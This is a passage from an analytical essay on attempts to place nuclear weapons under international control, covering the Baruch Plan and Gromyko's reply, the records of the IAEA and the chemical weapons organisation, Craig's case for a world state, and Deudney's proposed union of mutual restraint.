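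His colleagues also doubted that a warning would be enough. Oppenheimer had met Baruch's team in April and seemed sure that Americans would act quickly if a country broke the rules. John Hancock was not persuaded. In *Memorandum of Conversation*, his note of that discussion, he wrote that everyone had known quite well that Germany and Japan were rearming in the 1930s, yet the other powers had not prepared. He called this the crux of the issue, and I think the later history of arms control has mostly borne him out.

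Even without the veto, some country would still have had to fight the Soviet Union to enforce a Security Council vote to punish it. Abolishing the veto would have made that war lawful, which mattered more to Moscow than to Washington because the United States could usually count on a majority.

Baruch also specified that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the system of control, with its penalties, was working. This differed fairly little from the original plan, though Craig treats it as a hardening. The consultants had left the timing to negotiation, and Acheson's committee had stressed that the plan did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs at the outset. Groves thought the whole transition would take at least five years.

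### The Soviet reply

Andrei Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union on 19 June. He proposed a convention that would ban making or using atomic weapons and require their owners to destroy them within three months, according to Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021). Each government would punish offenders under its own laws.

| | Consultants, March 1946 | Baruch, June 1946 | Gromyko, June 1946 |
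|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority runs them | Nations keep them |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up at a stage to be negotiated | The United States gives them up once controls and penalties work | The United States destroys them within three months |
| A state that cheats | Other nations take countermeasures | The Security Council punishes it, and no member has a veto | The veto still protects the great powers |

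The Soviet government objected to the order of the plan's steps, the loss of the veto, and a foreign body running mines and factories inside a planned economy. Oppenheimer had foreseen the last objection. He told Baruch's team that the scheme was entirely incompatible with the Soviet system as it stood, and that the United States should make an honourable offer and find out whether the Russians wanted to cooperate. Soviet suspicion about the American bombs also had some basis. In August Admiral Turner reminded the American delegation that the United States had made no definite commitment to destroy its bombs, although the public seemed to think it had.

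But Gromyko's first proposal had no means of checking compliance. The Americans would have destroyed weapons that everyone knew about in return for a promise from the Soviet Union, a closed country that was already trying to build its own. Each side was asking the other to take the main risk first. In June 1947 the Soviet Union accepted an international commission with periodic inspections, but it still insisted on national ownership of the plants and a veto over punishment.

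On 30 December 1946, the Commission adopted a report that included Baruch's rule on the veto by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss 1946, reporting from the meeting). The vote had little effect, since no plan could work without the Soviet Union. *The Baruch Plan*, Wu's (1972) study for Congress, records that the Commission admitted a stalemate in May 1948 and that talks stopped in November 1949, shortly after news of the first Soviet test.

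### Could any version have succeeded?

Historians disagree about how much of the failure was Baruch's fault. Acheson later wrote that the demand for swift and sure punishment would almost certainly prevent Soviet acceptance. Wu criticises the American side for relying too much on a technical design and paying too little attention to what Moscow needed. On this view, a plan that kept the veto and set an early limit on American bombs might at least have led to real bargaining.

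Craig thinks no version of the plan had a chance. He argues that Stalin would never have opened his territory to inspectors from a body that Westerners would dominate, and that American leaders would never have given up the bomb while Soviet cheating was possible, especially after news of Soviet atomic spying broke in February 1946. He also points out that signing on Baruch's terms would at once have exposed Stalin to punishment he could not veto, because Washington already knew about the Soviet atomic project, and Stalin was aware of this. The historian Barton Bernstein likewise concluded in 1974 that neither government would take the risks that the other required.

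The evidence favours the pessimists. Stalin set up a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, within weeks of Hiroshima. The documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and Molotov, his foreign minister, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. On the American side, Hancock told the August 1946 meeting that he did not intend to compromise on basic principles. Groves wanted the talks to look fair and patient so that the world would support the United States if the Russians refused. Yet the same officials spent that meeting discussing where to put the plants and who should certify each stage, which suggests that they did not regard the plan only as propaganda.

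This evidence concerns whether two particular governments would have accepted an authority in 1946, not whether the authority would have worked if they had. The best evidence on the second question comes from the weaker bodies that states did agree to create.

### The agencies that states accepted

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, is close to the scheme that the consultants rejected. Nations own the mines, reactors and enrichment plants, and the agency inspects them. If the agency's board of governors finds that a state has broken its commitments, the board reports that state to the Security Council, where five great powers have vetoes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 exempts those five from its ban on nuclear weapons, though they voluntarily accept some inspections of civilian plants.

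The agency has done better against smaller states than the consultants would have predicted. Most countries that could build a bomb have not done so, though alliances and lack of interest explain some of that. North Korea is the clearest failure. Inspectors found discrepancies in its accounts in 1992, and the agency's board reported it to the Security Council in 1993. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other states had thirteen years of warning and did not stop it, as Hancock had feared.

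The great powers did agree on sanctions against Iran after the board reported it to the Security Council in 2006. In June 2025 the board again found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in nine days later. In both cases the agency supplied information and states decided how to act on it. The agency has never compelled a great power to do anything, and its founders gave it no means to do so.

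The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is harder for sceptics to dismiss because its rules apply equally to all members. Its founding convention came into force in 1997, allows no member to keep chemical weapons, and gives no member a veto in the organisation's own votes. By July 2023 its inspectors had verified the destruction of all the stockpiles its members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia had declared roughly 40,000 tonnes of that and the United States roughly 28,000. These two great powers destroyed their declared stockpiles under international inspection even though no authority could force them to.

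The United States and Russia destroyed their declared chemical weapons because they wanted to. The weapons are of limited use against a well-equipped army, and both countries had nuclear weapons to deter attack. The United States finished eleven years after its final deadline under the Chemical Weapons Convention and faced no penalty. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another country, but nobody did so in the convention's first twenty-five years. In 2018, months after the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had certified the end of Russia's declared stockpile, someone used a Soviet-designed nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. The organisation's laboratories confirmed the identity of the poison, and individual governments imposed the sanctions.

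In Syria, the organisation dealt with a weak state under a great power's protection. After a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, the United States threatened air strikes, and Russia helped arrange for Syria to join the convention instead. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and an international mission had removed them by June 2014. But the government had not given up everything. Investigators appointed by the United Nations and the organisation held the government responsible for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and Russia then vetoed the renewal of their mandate.

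Later events tested Baruch's idea on a small scale. Members of the organisation voted in 2018, over Russian opposition, to let it identify attackers itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. A body without a veto could therefore reach a judgement that the Security Council could not, but it had no way to make Syria hand over the remaining weapons. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the organisation estimated that the country might have more than 100 chemical weapons sites, compared with the 27 that Assad had declared.

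### Warning time and force

Neither agency has faced the problem the consultants set out to solve, a breakout by a great power. In a breakout, a party to an agreement rushes to acquire the forbidden capability before others can respond. The consultants believed that early warning could replace an international army. Their argument is better than it first looks, because the Authority would only have to ensure that the offender gained nothing from the breakout, not stop it.

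Suppose a country seizes its plant and needs 12 months to build a bomb, as Baruch thought possible. If the others take *m* months to notice and decide to seize their own plants, they will have bombs after 12 + *m* months, so the offender's monopoly lasts *m* months. If *m* is one, the offender may have a bomb or two and little time to exploit them. If *m* is eight, it may have enough bombs to dictate terms. Secret preparation lengthens the monopoly by shortening the offender's 12 months but not the others'. The other powers could bomb the seized plant with ordinary weapons before it produced anything, but that would mean starting a war with a great power.

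The safety of the plan therefore depends on a slow breakout and a quick response. The International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that a state with plutonium metal could turn it into bomb components in about 7 to 10 days, while its inspectors aim to detect a diversion of fresh plutonium within a month. A state with such a stock could therefore build a bomb before inspectors detected the diversion. The consultants knew that stockpiles were the weak point, and they wanted the Authority to keep them small and dilute.

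A quick response is harder to arrange, and at their August meeting the Americans disagreed about whether it required keeping some bombs. One member of the delegation argued for destroying every bomb so that nations would have a longer warning. Admiral Turner replied that punishment would have to be fast, and would be faster if some bombs still existed. General Lemnitzer feared that the first nation to build a bomb would gain too much if no international body had any. Another general suggested dividing the parts of bombs among several powers so that none could use them alone, but others objected that assembling them would take too long and that a great power could veto it.

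An authority with its own bombs would begin to turn into a state. It would need somewhere to keep them, and the Joint Chiefs had noted that the Security Council had no inviolable territory. It would also need troops to guard them against the host country and a commander who could use them without asking the great powers. An authority without bombs would avoid these problems but would have to rely on nations to act in time.

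So warning time can replace an international army if several great powers can respond and do. This arrangement still depends on force, because those powers would respond by arming themselves or going to war. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1962 that a disarmed world could also be dangerous, since in a crisis each side might rush to rearm for fear that the other would finish first.

Still, if the consultants' plan had failed, the offender would not necessarily have conquered the other nations. If they had rearmed in time, the world would have ended up in a nuclear standoff, as it did without the plan. Craig, who thinks only a world state would be enough, is probably right that Truman and Stalin each wanted a guarantee that the other had disarmed for good. But the consultants had asked only that a nation that kept its word still be relatively secure if the plan collapsed.

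## A world state with a monopoly of weapons

The 1946 plans would have given a world body the atomic plants and left armed force to the nations. Hans Morgenthau (by about 1960) and Campbell Craig both concluded that this cannot work, because whoever is to control nuclear weapons must first be able to disarm everyone else, and only a world state could do that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, practically nobody in current academic debates wants a world government modelled on a centralised national one.

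Craig takes his definition of a world state from *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (Wendt, 2003), which adapts the sociologist Max Weber's definition of the state. A world state in this sense has four features. It has a monopoly of force, so the people who control organised violence cannot make decisions independently of one another. It is legitimate, meaning that its subjects accept its power as right. An empire that ruled by terror alone would not be legitimate, though a monarchy or a communist state might be. It is sovereign, with the exclusive right to enforce the law. Finally, it can act as a single body, because its members put the common decision ahead of their own judgement.

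Wendt's world state could be quite loose. It would leave culture, economic policy and local politics to its members, and it could hand enforcement to national armies, perhaps on the model of NATO. He thinks a completed European Union extended to the whole world would qualify. Craig leaves the political features for later discussion, but he insists that the world state take every nuclear weapon from its members and stop anyone from building more. A national army that carries out the world state's orders can also refuse them, and if it has nuclear weapons, its refusal would end the monopoly. Wendt's version therefore depends much more on legitimacy than Craig's does.

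### The argument from Morgenthau to Craig

In 1947 Morgenthau described a world state as a potential "totalitarian monster". After briefly considering strategies for limited nuclear war, he changed his mind about a world state because of hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles. But he still thought that states arm because they compete for power, so they would not disarm until they had settled that competition. He rejected the two ways around this, having the West disarm alone or conquer the Soviet Union, which left diplomacy and modest arms control until the Cold War ended. He never worked out the idea of a world state in detail, and in the 1960s he turned to opposing the Vietnam War.

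Combined with Craig's version, the argument runs as follows:

1. An authority that is to end the danger of nuclear war must be able to make great powers obey it.
2. It cannot coerce a state that has nuclear weapons, so it must disarm them all.
3. Under any weaker arrangement, a state could hide or rebuild weapons, and every government knows this.
4. No state will give up its nuclear weapons while there is any risk that another is cheating.
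5. Only a world state with a monopoly of weapons can remove that risk.
6. So only a world state can end the danger of nuclear war.

In support of premise 2, Craig expects that a world government without the monopoly would sooner or later face a nuclear-armed member that refused to obey. The government would have to fight a nuclear war or give way, and if it gave way it would no longer be governing. He also thinks the great powers must create the world state by compromise and before a nuclear war, since the survivors might see the logic of a world state too late.

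The argument depends most on premise 4. If states could tolerate some risk of cheating, they might disarm under good but imperfect inspection, and a world state would be unnecessary.

### How much risk of cheating is tolerable

The American military chiefs believed premise 4 in 1946. Cheating matters more as arsenals shrink. If two powers have 1,500 warheads each, the balance between them hardly changes when one hides another 20, but if both are supposed to have none, the one with 20 is the only nuclear power in the world. This may help explain why the United States and Russia have cut their combined arsenals by more than four-fifths since the 1980s but have never come close to abolishing them.

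But a government that refuses to accept any risk of cheating still faces the risk of nuclear war, which may be considerable. *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) cites a wargame of a US-China conflict over Taiwan in which three of fifteen runs ended in a strategic nuclear exchange.

The two risks can be compared. Let *e* be the chance that a rival hides weapons and uses them to get its way, and *V* the loss from having to submit. Let *r* be the chance of nuclear war if everyone stays armed, *r*′ the chance if everyone officially disarms, and *D* the loss from such a war. Disarming is then the better bet if

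*e* × *V* < (*r* − *r*′) × *D*.

Suppose that over thirty years *r* is 0.1 and *r*′ is 0.04, with *D* at 100 and *V* at 30. The right side is 6, so a government should disarm even if there is nearly a 20 per cent chance that its rival will cheat successfully. These numbers are invented, but they show that premise 4 is too strong as a claim about what governments have reason to do. The physicist Leo Szilard made a related complaint at a 1961 meeting of the Pugwash conferences, which grew out of Russell's manifesto. In *On Disarmament* (1961), he wrote that inspection looked almost impossible only because people were used to thinking of a foolproof treaty.

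Premise 4 is stronger as a prediction of what governments will do. It is not true of every state, since South Africa dismantled its six bombs around 1990 without any guarantee about other countries' weapons. But South Africa faced no nuclear-armed rival, and no great power has given up its nuclear weapons on any terms.

Lewis-Jones points out that neither Craig nor Deudney explains why governments that recognise the nuclear danger don't act on it. He thinks the main reason is "ontological security", a state's need for a stable sense of what it is, rather than fear of cheating. States maintain this sense through routines, which can support a state's identity even while they put its people in danger. Deterrence is one such routine. NATO, for example, declares that it will remain a nuclear alliance for as long as nuclear weapons exist. Disarmament would require these governments to become a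 different kind of power, and he thinks they resist that more than they fear destruction.

He infers this partly from the claim that deterrence cannot serve survival because it puts survival at risk. But a government can choose deterrence purely to survive if it thinks disarmament would be even more dangerous, as the Joint Chiefs did. Britain and France are better evidence for his view, since both keep nuclear weapons even though the United States has promised to defend them. They can reply, however, that the United States might not keep its promise.

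If Lewis-Jones is right, Craig's world state is harder to reach than Craig supposes, because nuclear powers might refuse even a perfect guarantee that their rivals had disarmed. Lewis-Jones wants the great powers to replace deterrence with "common security" rather than form a world state. They would recognise one another's equal right to survival and sovereign status, and then disarm. He argues that liberal states could come to see this as truer to their values than threatening to destroy cities. But he says little about how they would deal with a state that cheated.

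### Rearmament and the world force

The comparison above assumed that disarmament makes nuclear war less likely, so that *r*′ is lower than *r*. Schelling's 1962 warning about a race to rearm is a reason to doubt this, and he repeated the warning in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009). Destroying the weapons does not destroy the knowledge of how to make them, so he thought "having the bomb" was best described by how many weapons a government could produce and how soon. The United States took about five years to build its first bombs, and Schelling guessed that by then India could do it in a few weeks or less.

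Every former nuclear power would therefore keep plans for rapid rearmament. The first to rearm could bomb its rivals' laboratories or demand that they let its inspectors in to dismantle everything. Governments might deter one another by promising to match any rearmament at once, but they would also have reason to strike first. Schelling expected "a nervous world" and preferred the existing one, in which large and well-protected arsenals give nobody much reason to hurry.

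A world force with its own bombs would change this race, because any state that tried to rearm would start far behind. *Atoms for Police* (Musto 2020) recounts that several Americans proposed such a force at the beginning of the atomic age. In May 1944 James Conant, a leader of the wartime bomb project, sketched an international commission that would keep an arsenal in Canada, guarded by an air force and 10,000 men. The guards could bomb any country that tried to seize the arsenal, including Canada or the United States. In November 1945 Harold Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota, publicly proposed a United Nations air force with five bombs at each of five bases around the world. No nation could supply more than a fifth of its personnel, and a tax on international travel would pay for it.

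Critics asked where the bases would be and who would give the orders. The chemist Harold Urey observed that Americans would not want the force based in Europe or Asia, and that people there would not want it in America. If it were somewhere remote, everyone would fear that a new Hitler might take it over. George Fielding Eliot, a military writer, calculated that the plan put the life or death of everyone in the hands of about 5,000 men. By October 1945, even Conant was less enthusiastic, and he wrote that the force should have only enough bombs to destroy a few cities.

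When the Kennedy administration briefly considered a nuclear-armed United Nations force as part of general disarmament, how it would be commanded was still unsettled. Schelling's essay *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963) leaves open whether soldiers or civilians would run the force and how much freedom they would have. It allows that distrustful politicians might appoint generals to command on alternate days, as the Roman senate did during Hannibal's invasion. This would make a coup harder but would also slow the force's response, and a race to rearm might last only weeks.

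### Five hidden warheads

Suppose a world state exists, its force follows Stassen's plan, and a whistle-blower reveals that a large industrial country, a former nuclear power, has hidden five warheads. The secret would have been easy to keep. Schelling noted that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, or could lie at the bottom of a well where radiation detectors would miss it. He thought only a whistle-blower was likely to expose it.

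The world state would first try ordinary law enforcement. Its courts would have authority over individuals, so it could order the arrest of the officials responsible. If the local police obeyed, the crisis would end without any fighting. This is an advantage over a treaty, under which the same officials would be carrying out their government's lawful orders.

If the country's government refused, the options would be much worse. A blockade might take months to work, while the country could build more warheads in weeks. The world force could bomb the sites with conventional weapons, but it would have to destroy all five warheads. If it had a 90 per cent chance of destroying each, independently of the others, there would be a 41 per cent chance that at least one survived. The force could threaten to use its own nuclear weapons, but it would be threatening to kill millions of its own citizens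 over five warheads that nobody had fired. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, warned that others might not believe a world authority's threats and that its weapons might be open to surprise attack. If one of the five bases were in the offending country, the government might seize it and would then have ten bombs against the world force's twenty.

A country with five or ten bombs could not conquer the world, but it might well deter an attack on itself. North Korea has built a few dozen warheads, and nobody has disarmed it, but it hasn't been able to dictate to its neighbours.

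This case creates a dilemma for Craig. If five warheads are enough to protect a state from coercion, the monopoly has to be perfect, and a world state could not be sure of that any more than inspectors could, so premise 5 is false. States that will accept no risk of cheating would also never hand their weapons to the world state, because another state might keep a few. If five warheads are not enough, premise 2 is false for small arsenals, and an authority with a large superiority could govern without a complete monopoly. Craig seems committed to the first view, since he calls even a few nuclear missiles strategically decisive. In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, Bollfrass (2009) leans towards the second and argues that Schelling overrated what a handful of warheads could achieve.

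Craig's best reply is probably that a world state would reduce the risk further than any treaty could. It could search without a national government's permission, protect informers and punish individuals, and it would already have bombs if someone began to rearm. That is plausible, but it makes a world state the safer option rather than the only solution, and the added safety has to be weighed against the dangers of a world state.

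### World civil war

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz expected an attempt at world government to make states prepare for a world civil war. He reasoned that a central authority has to be very powerful to protect strong states from one another, and that the more powerful it is, the more those states will fight to control it. He also pointed out that the deadliest wars of the century after Napoleon took place within states. The Taiping Rebellion in China may have killed 20 million people.

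The usual reply, that civil wars are rare in established states and can generally be contained, is true of rich, stable countries but not of states in general. The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin counted 127 civil wars between 1945 and 1999, compared with 25 wars between states, and the civil wars killed about five times as many people. They also found that newly independent states were at higher risk of civil war. A world state would be new, and at first it would contain all the governments that had recently been prepared to destroy each other.

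The point about containment is stronger, because a civil war need not threaten civilisation if the rebels have no nuclear weapons. Russia fought two wars in Chechnya without a nuclear explosion. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 with nearly 30,000 warheads, some of them in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and by 1996 those three countries had sent theirs to Russia. But Russia was the obvious successor, and the United States helped to arrange and pay for the transfer. If a world state split into roughly equal factions, there would be no obvious successor and no outside power to help, and whichever faction held the bases would have the weapons.

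A monopoly of weapons is therefore not sufficient, because the force must also obey the world state when it acts against the soldiers' own countries. Morgenthau (1963) argued in *The Political Conditions for an International Police Force* that a police force must be reliable as well as effective, and that a reliable force shares its political authorities' ideas of law and justice. Sharing these ideas is close to what Wendt means by legitimacy, and weapons can't produce it. A strict monopoly is also unnecessary if a large superiority in weapons would be enough to keep small cheats in check. Still, great powers that distrust each other may not disarm completely without something close to a monopoly. But Morgenthau thought they would have to settle their contest for power before they could create one, and such a settlement would already have removed much of the danger of war between them.

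## Deudney's union of mutual restraint

Craig wants a world state to protect people from nuclear war, but nobody could resist such a state if it turned on them. In *Bounding Power*, Deudney argues that anarchy and hierarchy both threaten security, because people can die when nothing restrains their neighbours or when nothing restrains their own rulers. He agrees with Craig that nuclear weapons have made a world of independent states too dangerous, but disagrees about what should replace it.

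### How far violence reaches

Deudney's argument starts from what he calls "violence interdependence", the degree to which people can do one another violent harm. In *Theory Talk #60*, an interview with Theory Talks, he distinguishes four degrees: absent, weak, strong and intense. Geography and technology determine which one applies. Two peoples on either side of an ocean that neither can cross have no violence interdependence. Where it is weak or strong, people can put up with anarchy, though life may be nasty. Where it is intense, they need a common government to be secure.

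As weapons reach further and destroy more, the area that needs a common government grows. By 1945 industrial warfare had overwhelmed states the size of France or Germany, and the two strongest powers were the size of continents. A missile can now carry a nuclear warhead anywhere in under an hour, so the area that needs a common government is the whole Earth.

Deudney's theory describes what people need in order to be safe, and he does not claim that they will get it. He expects either a catastrophic war or some form of world government. But he offers no measure of where "strong" ends and "intense" begins. Waltz would also say that two countries able to destroy each other within the hour are safer for it. Deudney replies that the Cold War was more dangerous than people thought. Historians now believe that the Cuban missile crisis came closer to nuclear use than earlier accounts suggested,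 and there were many accidents with weapons and warning systems. That is a fair point, but he also concedes to Theory Talks that nobody has good grounds for saying how likely nuclear use is. His claim that anarchy has become intolerable is therefore a judgement about risk, as is Craig's.

Deudney's theory goes further than Craig's on remedies. States have traditionally protected people by concentrating force and keeping it ready to use. Deudney thinks this made sense when violence was scarce and slow, since a ruler had to work hard to raise an army. Nuclear violence is plentiful and fast, so he recommends instead taking forces off alert, slowing them down and dividing control over them among several parties. He regards arms control as the early stage of a government, whereas most writers treat it as a branch of diplomacy.

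### The American union before 1861

Theorists usually place political orders on a line from anarchy to hierarchy. Deudney adds a third type, "negarchy", which lies outside that line. The members of a negarchy restrain one another so thoroughly that none can do as it likes or command the rest.

Deudney's main example is the United States between the Constitution and the Civil War, which he describes in *The Philadelphian system* (1995). The union had no monopoly on legitimate force, because each state had its own militia. James Madison calculated in the *Federalist* that a federal army could never exceed 25,000 or 30,000 men and would face nearly half a million militiamen. But the states were not independent. The Constitution forbade them to make treaties, and they needed the consent of Congress to keep regular troops in peacetime or, unless invaded, to go to war. When farmers in western Pennsylvania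 rebelled against a whiskey tax in 1794, President Washington put the rebellion down with about 13,000 militiamen from four states.

The union also contained a balance of power. Congress tended to admit free and slave states in pairs, such as Illinois with Alabama and Maine with Missouri, so that neither side could outvote the other in the Senate. The balance failed in the 1850s, when California, Minnesota and Oregon joined as free states. That put the free states ahead eighteen to fifteen, and the South saw little chance of catching up. Seven slave states seceded after Abraham Lincoln's election. In April 1861 Lincoln called for 75,000 militiamen to bring them back, and four more states left the union rather than send troops against their neighbours. The war killed about 700,000 soldiers, and the victors built a much stronger central government. Deudney dates the end of the American negarchy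 to this war.

The case shows that a union can keep order among armed members for about seventy years without a supreme ruler. It also shows how such a union can fail. Calling on the other members' militias worked against a few thousand farmers whom no state supported, but when the union tried this against a bloc of states, more states joined the bloc. The Americans also shared a language and English law, and had an ocean between them and the great powers of Europe, and Deudney grants that the union owed something to these conditions. The limits on central power helped slaveholders keep millions of people enslaved, because restraints that protect members from a central ruler can also protect members that tyrannise their own people.

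### A government without foreign enemies

The framers of the American Constitution considered having two executives, like the consuls of republican Rome. They chose a single commander-in-chief because they remembered Cannae, where Hannibal destroyed a Roman army under divided command. *The Philadelphian system* argues that competition with other powers later made the republic more hierarchical by strengthening the presidency at the expense of Congress.

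A world government would have no foreign enemies, so it would need no army to fight them, and much of the usual case for military secrecy and a single commander would disappear. Deudney therefore thinks that a world government need not look like an enlarged nation-state. He argues against colonising space on the same grounds, because if people settled Mars, Earth would have foreign relations again and would have to arm itself.

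But the lack of an enemy also makes a union harder to form. The American states united partly from fear of European powers. In *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, Deudney (2016) accepts that state-building traditionally had two causes, a shared enemy and conquest. A world state would have no shared enemy, and nuclear weapons have blocked conquest because they make a rival easier to destroy but harder to subdue. He uses this to explain why a world state is unlikely to form, and hopes that mutual restraint can grow without either cause. But the lack of a common enemy would hinder a union of restraint as much as it would a world state.

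Craig also argues that a world union would have no foreign enemies only once every state had joined. If Russia or China stayed out, the union would have to keep nuclear weapons, and a command able to use them, for fear of blackmail. Even a complete union might find that one of its members had secretly rearmed. The absence of foreign enemies would therefore remove one reason for a powerful central government, but it would not solve the problem of a member that cheats.

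### The design

Deudney long described his union in general terms. In 2024, Deudney, in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, listed its main parts.

The first part concerns fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium needed to make any nuclear weapon. The members would inventory the world's entire stock, stop producing plutonium, enrich less uranium, and then reduce what remained. Deudney is encouraged by how little there is, roughly enough to fill a high school gymnasium, and by the radiation it gives off. But a complete inventory may be impossible. The American government's accounts of its plutonium up to 2009 leave about 2.4 tonnes unexplained, enough for 300 bombs at 8 kilograms each. The gap is probably due to measurement errors and material lost in waste.

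No one, including the union itself, would keep nuclear weapons deployed. Deudney considers both giving the remaining capability to a global military guardian and burning or burying all the material, but he expects nuclear states to resist either option. He prefers a "recessed deterrent", an idea he shares with the American writer Jonathan Schell. Members would keep the means to rebuild weapons at isolated, heavily fortified sites with their own air and missile defences. The sites would be alike in every member state, and members would watch one another's closely. The aim is a long delay between deciding to use nuclear weapons and having any to use.

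The delay would give political institutions time to act. Today, a president can order a nuclear launch alone. Under Deudney's scheme, several "concurrent authorities" would have to agree before anyone used a weapon, though he leaves open who they would be. Each member would write matching restraints into its own constitution, and Deudney says this would work without "a general enforcer of restraint". Leaders and officials who broke the rules would be personally liable under criminal law, and their office would only partly protect them. Courts open to everyone would have jurisdiction over such cases in every country, and police would follow common standards.

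He also wants to slow the invention of new weapons. States would publish their weapons test results, or test only in cooperation with all the others, and would open their laboratories, as the physicist Niels Bohr proposed in 1950. He suggests shared school lessons on nuclear war and regular ceremonies at which leaders swear to keep the rules. He also thinks the members might occasionally set off a bomb in a remote place, with the responsible officials sitting as close as they safely could.

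Finally, members could leave. Deudney calls the union "confederal, not federal" for this reason. The American Constitution did not say whether a state could secede, and the Civil War settled the question. A right to withdraw would spare the nuclear union a war over secession and give members a way out if the union became oppressive.

### When a member starts to rebuild

Deudney's design suggests how a violation would unfold, though he gives no example of one. Suppose the president of a large member state orders the staff of its guarded site to start making bombs.

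The order would be illegal under the country's own constitution unless the other authorities had approved it. Staff who obeyed could face prosecution at home, or abroad if they travelled. Some might refuse, and others might tell the foreign monitors. These checks are the design's best defence against a reckless leader acting alone. They would do less against a united government whose people believed their country was in danger.

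If the work went ahead, the monitors would report it and the other members could start rebuilding too. Suppose the first bomb takes 60 days, the monitors need two days to be sure, and the other members' authorities take two weeks to approve a response. The offender would then be the only nuclear power for about 16 days. Most of that lead would come from the union's own safeguards, because the other members would still follow the rule that several authorities must agree, which the offender ignored. The members could cut the lead to two days by agreeing in advance that a confirmed violation lets everyone rebuild at once, but then one mistaken report could start a worldwide arms race.

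The members probably could not stop the offender by bombing its site. Deudney wants the sites fortified so that nobody can gain by attacking them, which partly answers Schelling's fear that the first country to rearm would destroy its rivals' laboratories. But the same fortifications would protect the offender. An open violation would probably leave several countries with nuclear weapons again, deterring one another as they do now. Deudney calls this kind of failure "graceful degradation", a term from engineering.

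Secret weapons are a harder case. Suppose the offender has hidden five finished warheads, and ten other members each have a guarded site. Even if each warhead destroyed a site, five sites would be left, and the survivors could have bombs in about 60 days. A government that knows it will face retaliation in two months has nearly as much reason to hold back as one that expects it within the hour. But it might hope to win before then by threatening cities, and the other members would have to hold out in the meantime. If rebuilding took a year, leaders would have more time to calm down in a crisis, but this danger would be worse because nobody could retaliate in kind against a successful cheat for a year.

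### Would the design need a ruler?

Craig argues that, to find hidden weapons, the union would have to develop powers of search and coercion until it became the hierarchy Deudney wants to avoid. This objection is to the design itself, so it would apply even if every government joined willingly.

Deudney's best reply is that the union does not have to find every bomb, because the guarded sites let the other members rearm if the search fails. Craig's objection is decisive only if a cheat with a few hidden warheads could dictate to countries able to rearm in two months. That seems doubtful when those countries are large and numerous, but less doubtful for a small neighbour with no site of its own.

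Deudney's reply works less well for courts and police. Common standards of policing do not settle who would arrest a president. If the national police must do it, enforcement depends on the government that broke the law, and if foreign police may do it by force, some authority above the state is giving orders. The threat of prosecution could still deter officials who want to travel or who expect to lose power. But the United States, Russia and China have not joined the International Criminal Court, and a 2002 American law lets the president use force to free Americans whom the court detains. Liberal great powers may dislike personal liability as much as illiberal ones do.

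### Would the great powers join?

Craig's main objection concerns who would run the union. Deudney and Ikenberry's 2012 paper *Democratic Internationalism* proposed a strategy for American foreign policy that aimed at the "worldwide triumph of the liberal vision", a phrase Craig quotes. Craig concludes that only the United States could lead in creating a liberal world order, and that Russia and China would see it as American rule, as Stalin saw the Baruch Plan. He asks whether the United States would disarm under a body dominated by Russian and Chinese officials. If not, he sees no reason why Russia and China should disarm under one dominated by Americans.

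Deudney has several answers. The union he described in 2024 gives no one command of a nuclear force, so there is less for Americans to dominate. He suggests that countries without nuclear weapons, which already support the treaty banning them, could start some of the educational and ceremonial measures and then press the nuclear powers to join. In a 2016 interview, he said the United States had in many ways become the main obstacle to reforming world order. The 2012 paper also called for giving rising powers a larger share of authority in global institutions. The Council on Foreign Relations published that paper, but a commentary from the Council expressed doubt that the future of world order would depend more on "tired democracies" than on China and other rising powers.

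His best evidence is Mikhail Gorbachev, who led an illiberal superpower. Deudney argues that one-world ideas about nuclear danger guided Gorbachev, who revised Marxist doctrine to put the survival of humanity before class struggle. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. American inspectors then lived outside a Soviet missile factory for years. An illiberal great power can therefore accept intrusive limits without a ruler above it. But Gorbachev was liberalising his country at the time, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Both sides also kept thousands of other warheads, so cheating would have gained either of them little.

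Craig presents American leadership as a problem of getting the union started, but illiberal members would also cause problems once it was running. Requiring several authorities to approve the use of a weapon is a restraint only if each of them can refuse. China's legislature voted 2,958 to 2 in 2018 to remove the limit on presidential terms, so giving it a veto would not restrain the Communist Party. The union could give the veto to a foreign authority instead, but then Beijing could rightly object that outsiders controlled part of its defence. So Deudney's design seems to work best among states with independent courts and legislatures, although he does not require members to be liberal.

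### Urgency and the slow route

Craig says that if all the great powers must become liberal first, Deudney is asking the world to wait, even though Deudney also says the nuclear danger is urgent. The political scientist Takashi Inoguchi also questioned the route in a 2008 review of Deudney's book. He wondered how anyone could reach such a world government without the violence and hierarchy it is supposed to prevent.

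Deudney answers that states can build the union through successively deeper steps of arms control, each of which makes the world somewhat safer even if the next never comes. That is an advantage over a world state, which offers little protection until it is nearly complete. Governments could take warheads off missiles, or ban ballistic missiles altogether, without first agreeing on courts or constitutions. They need not agree that the last step is desirable to take the early ones. Rivals can take such steps together, as Washington and Moscow did, so a liberal union would not have to face armed outsiders at any stage.

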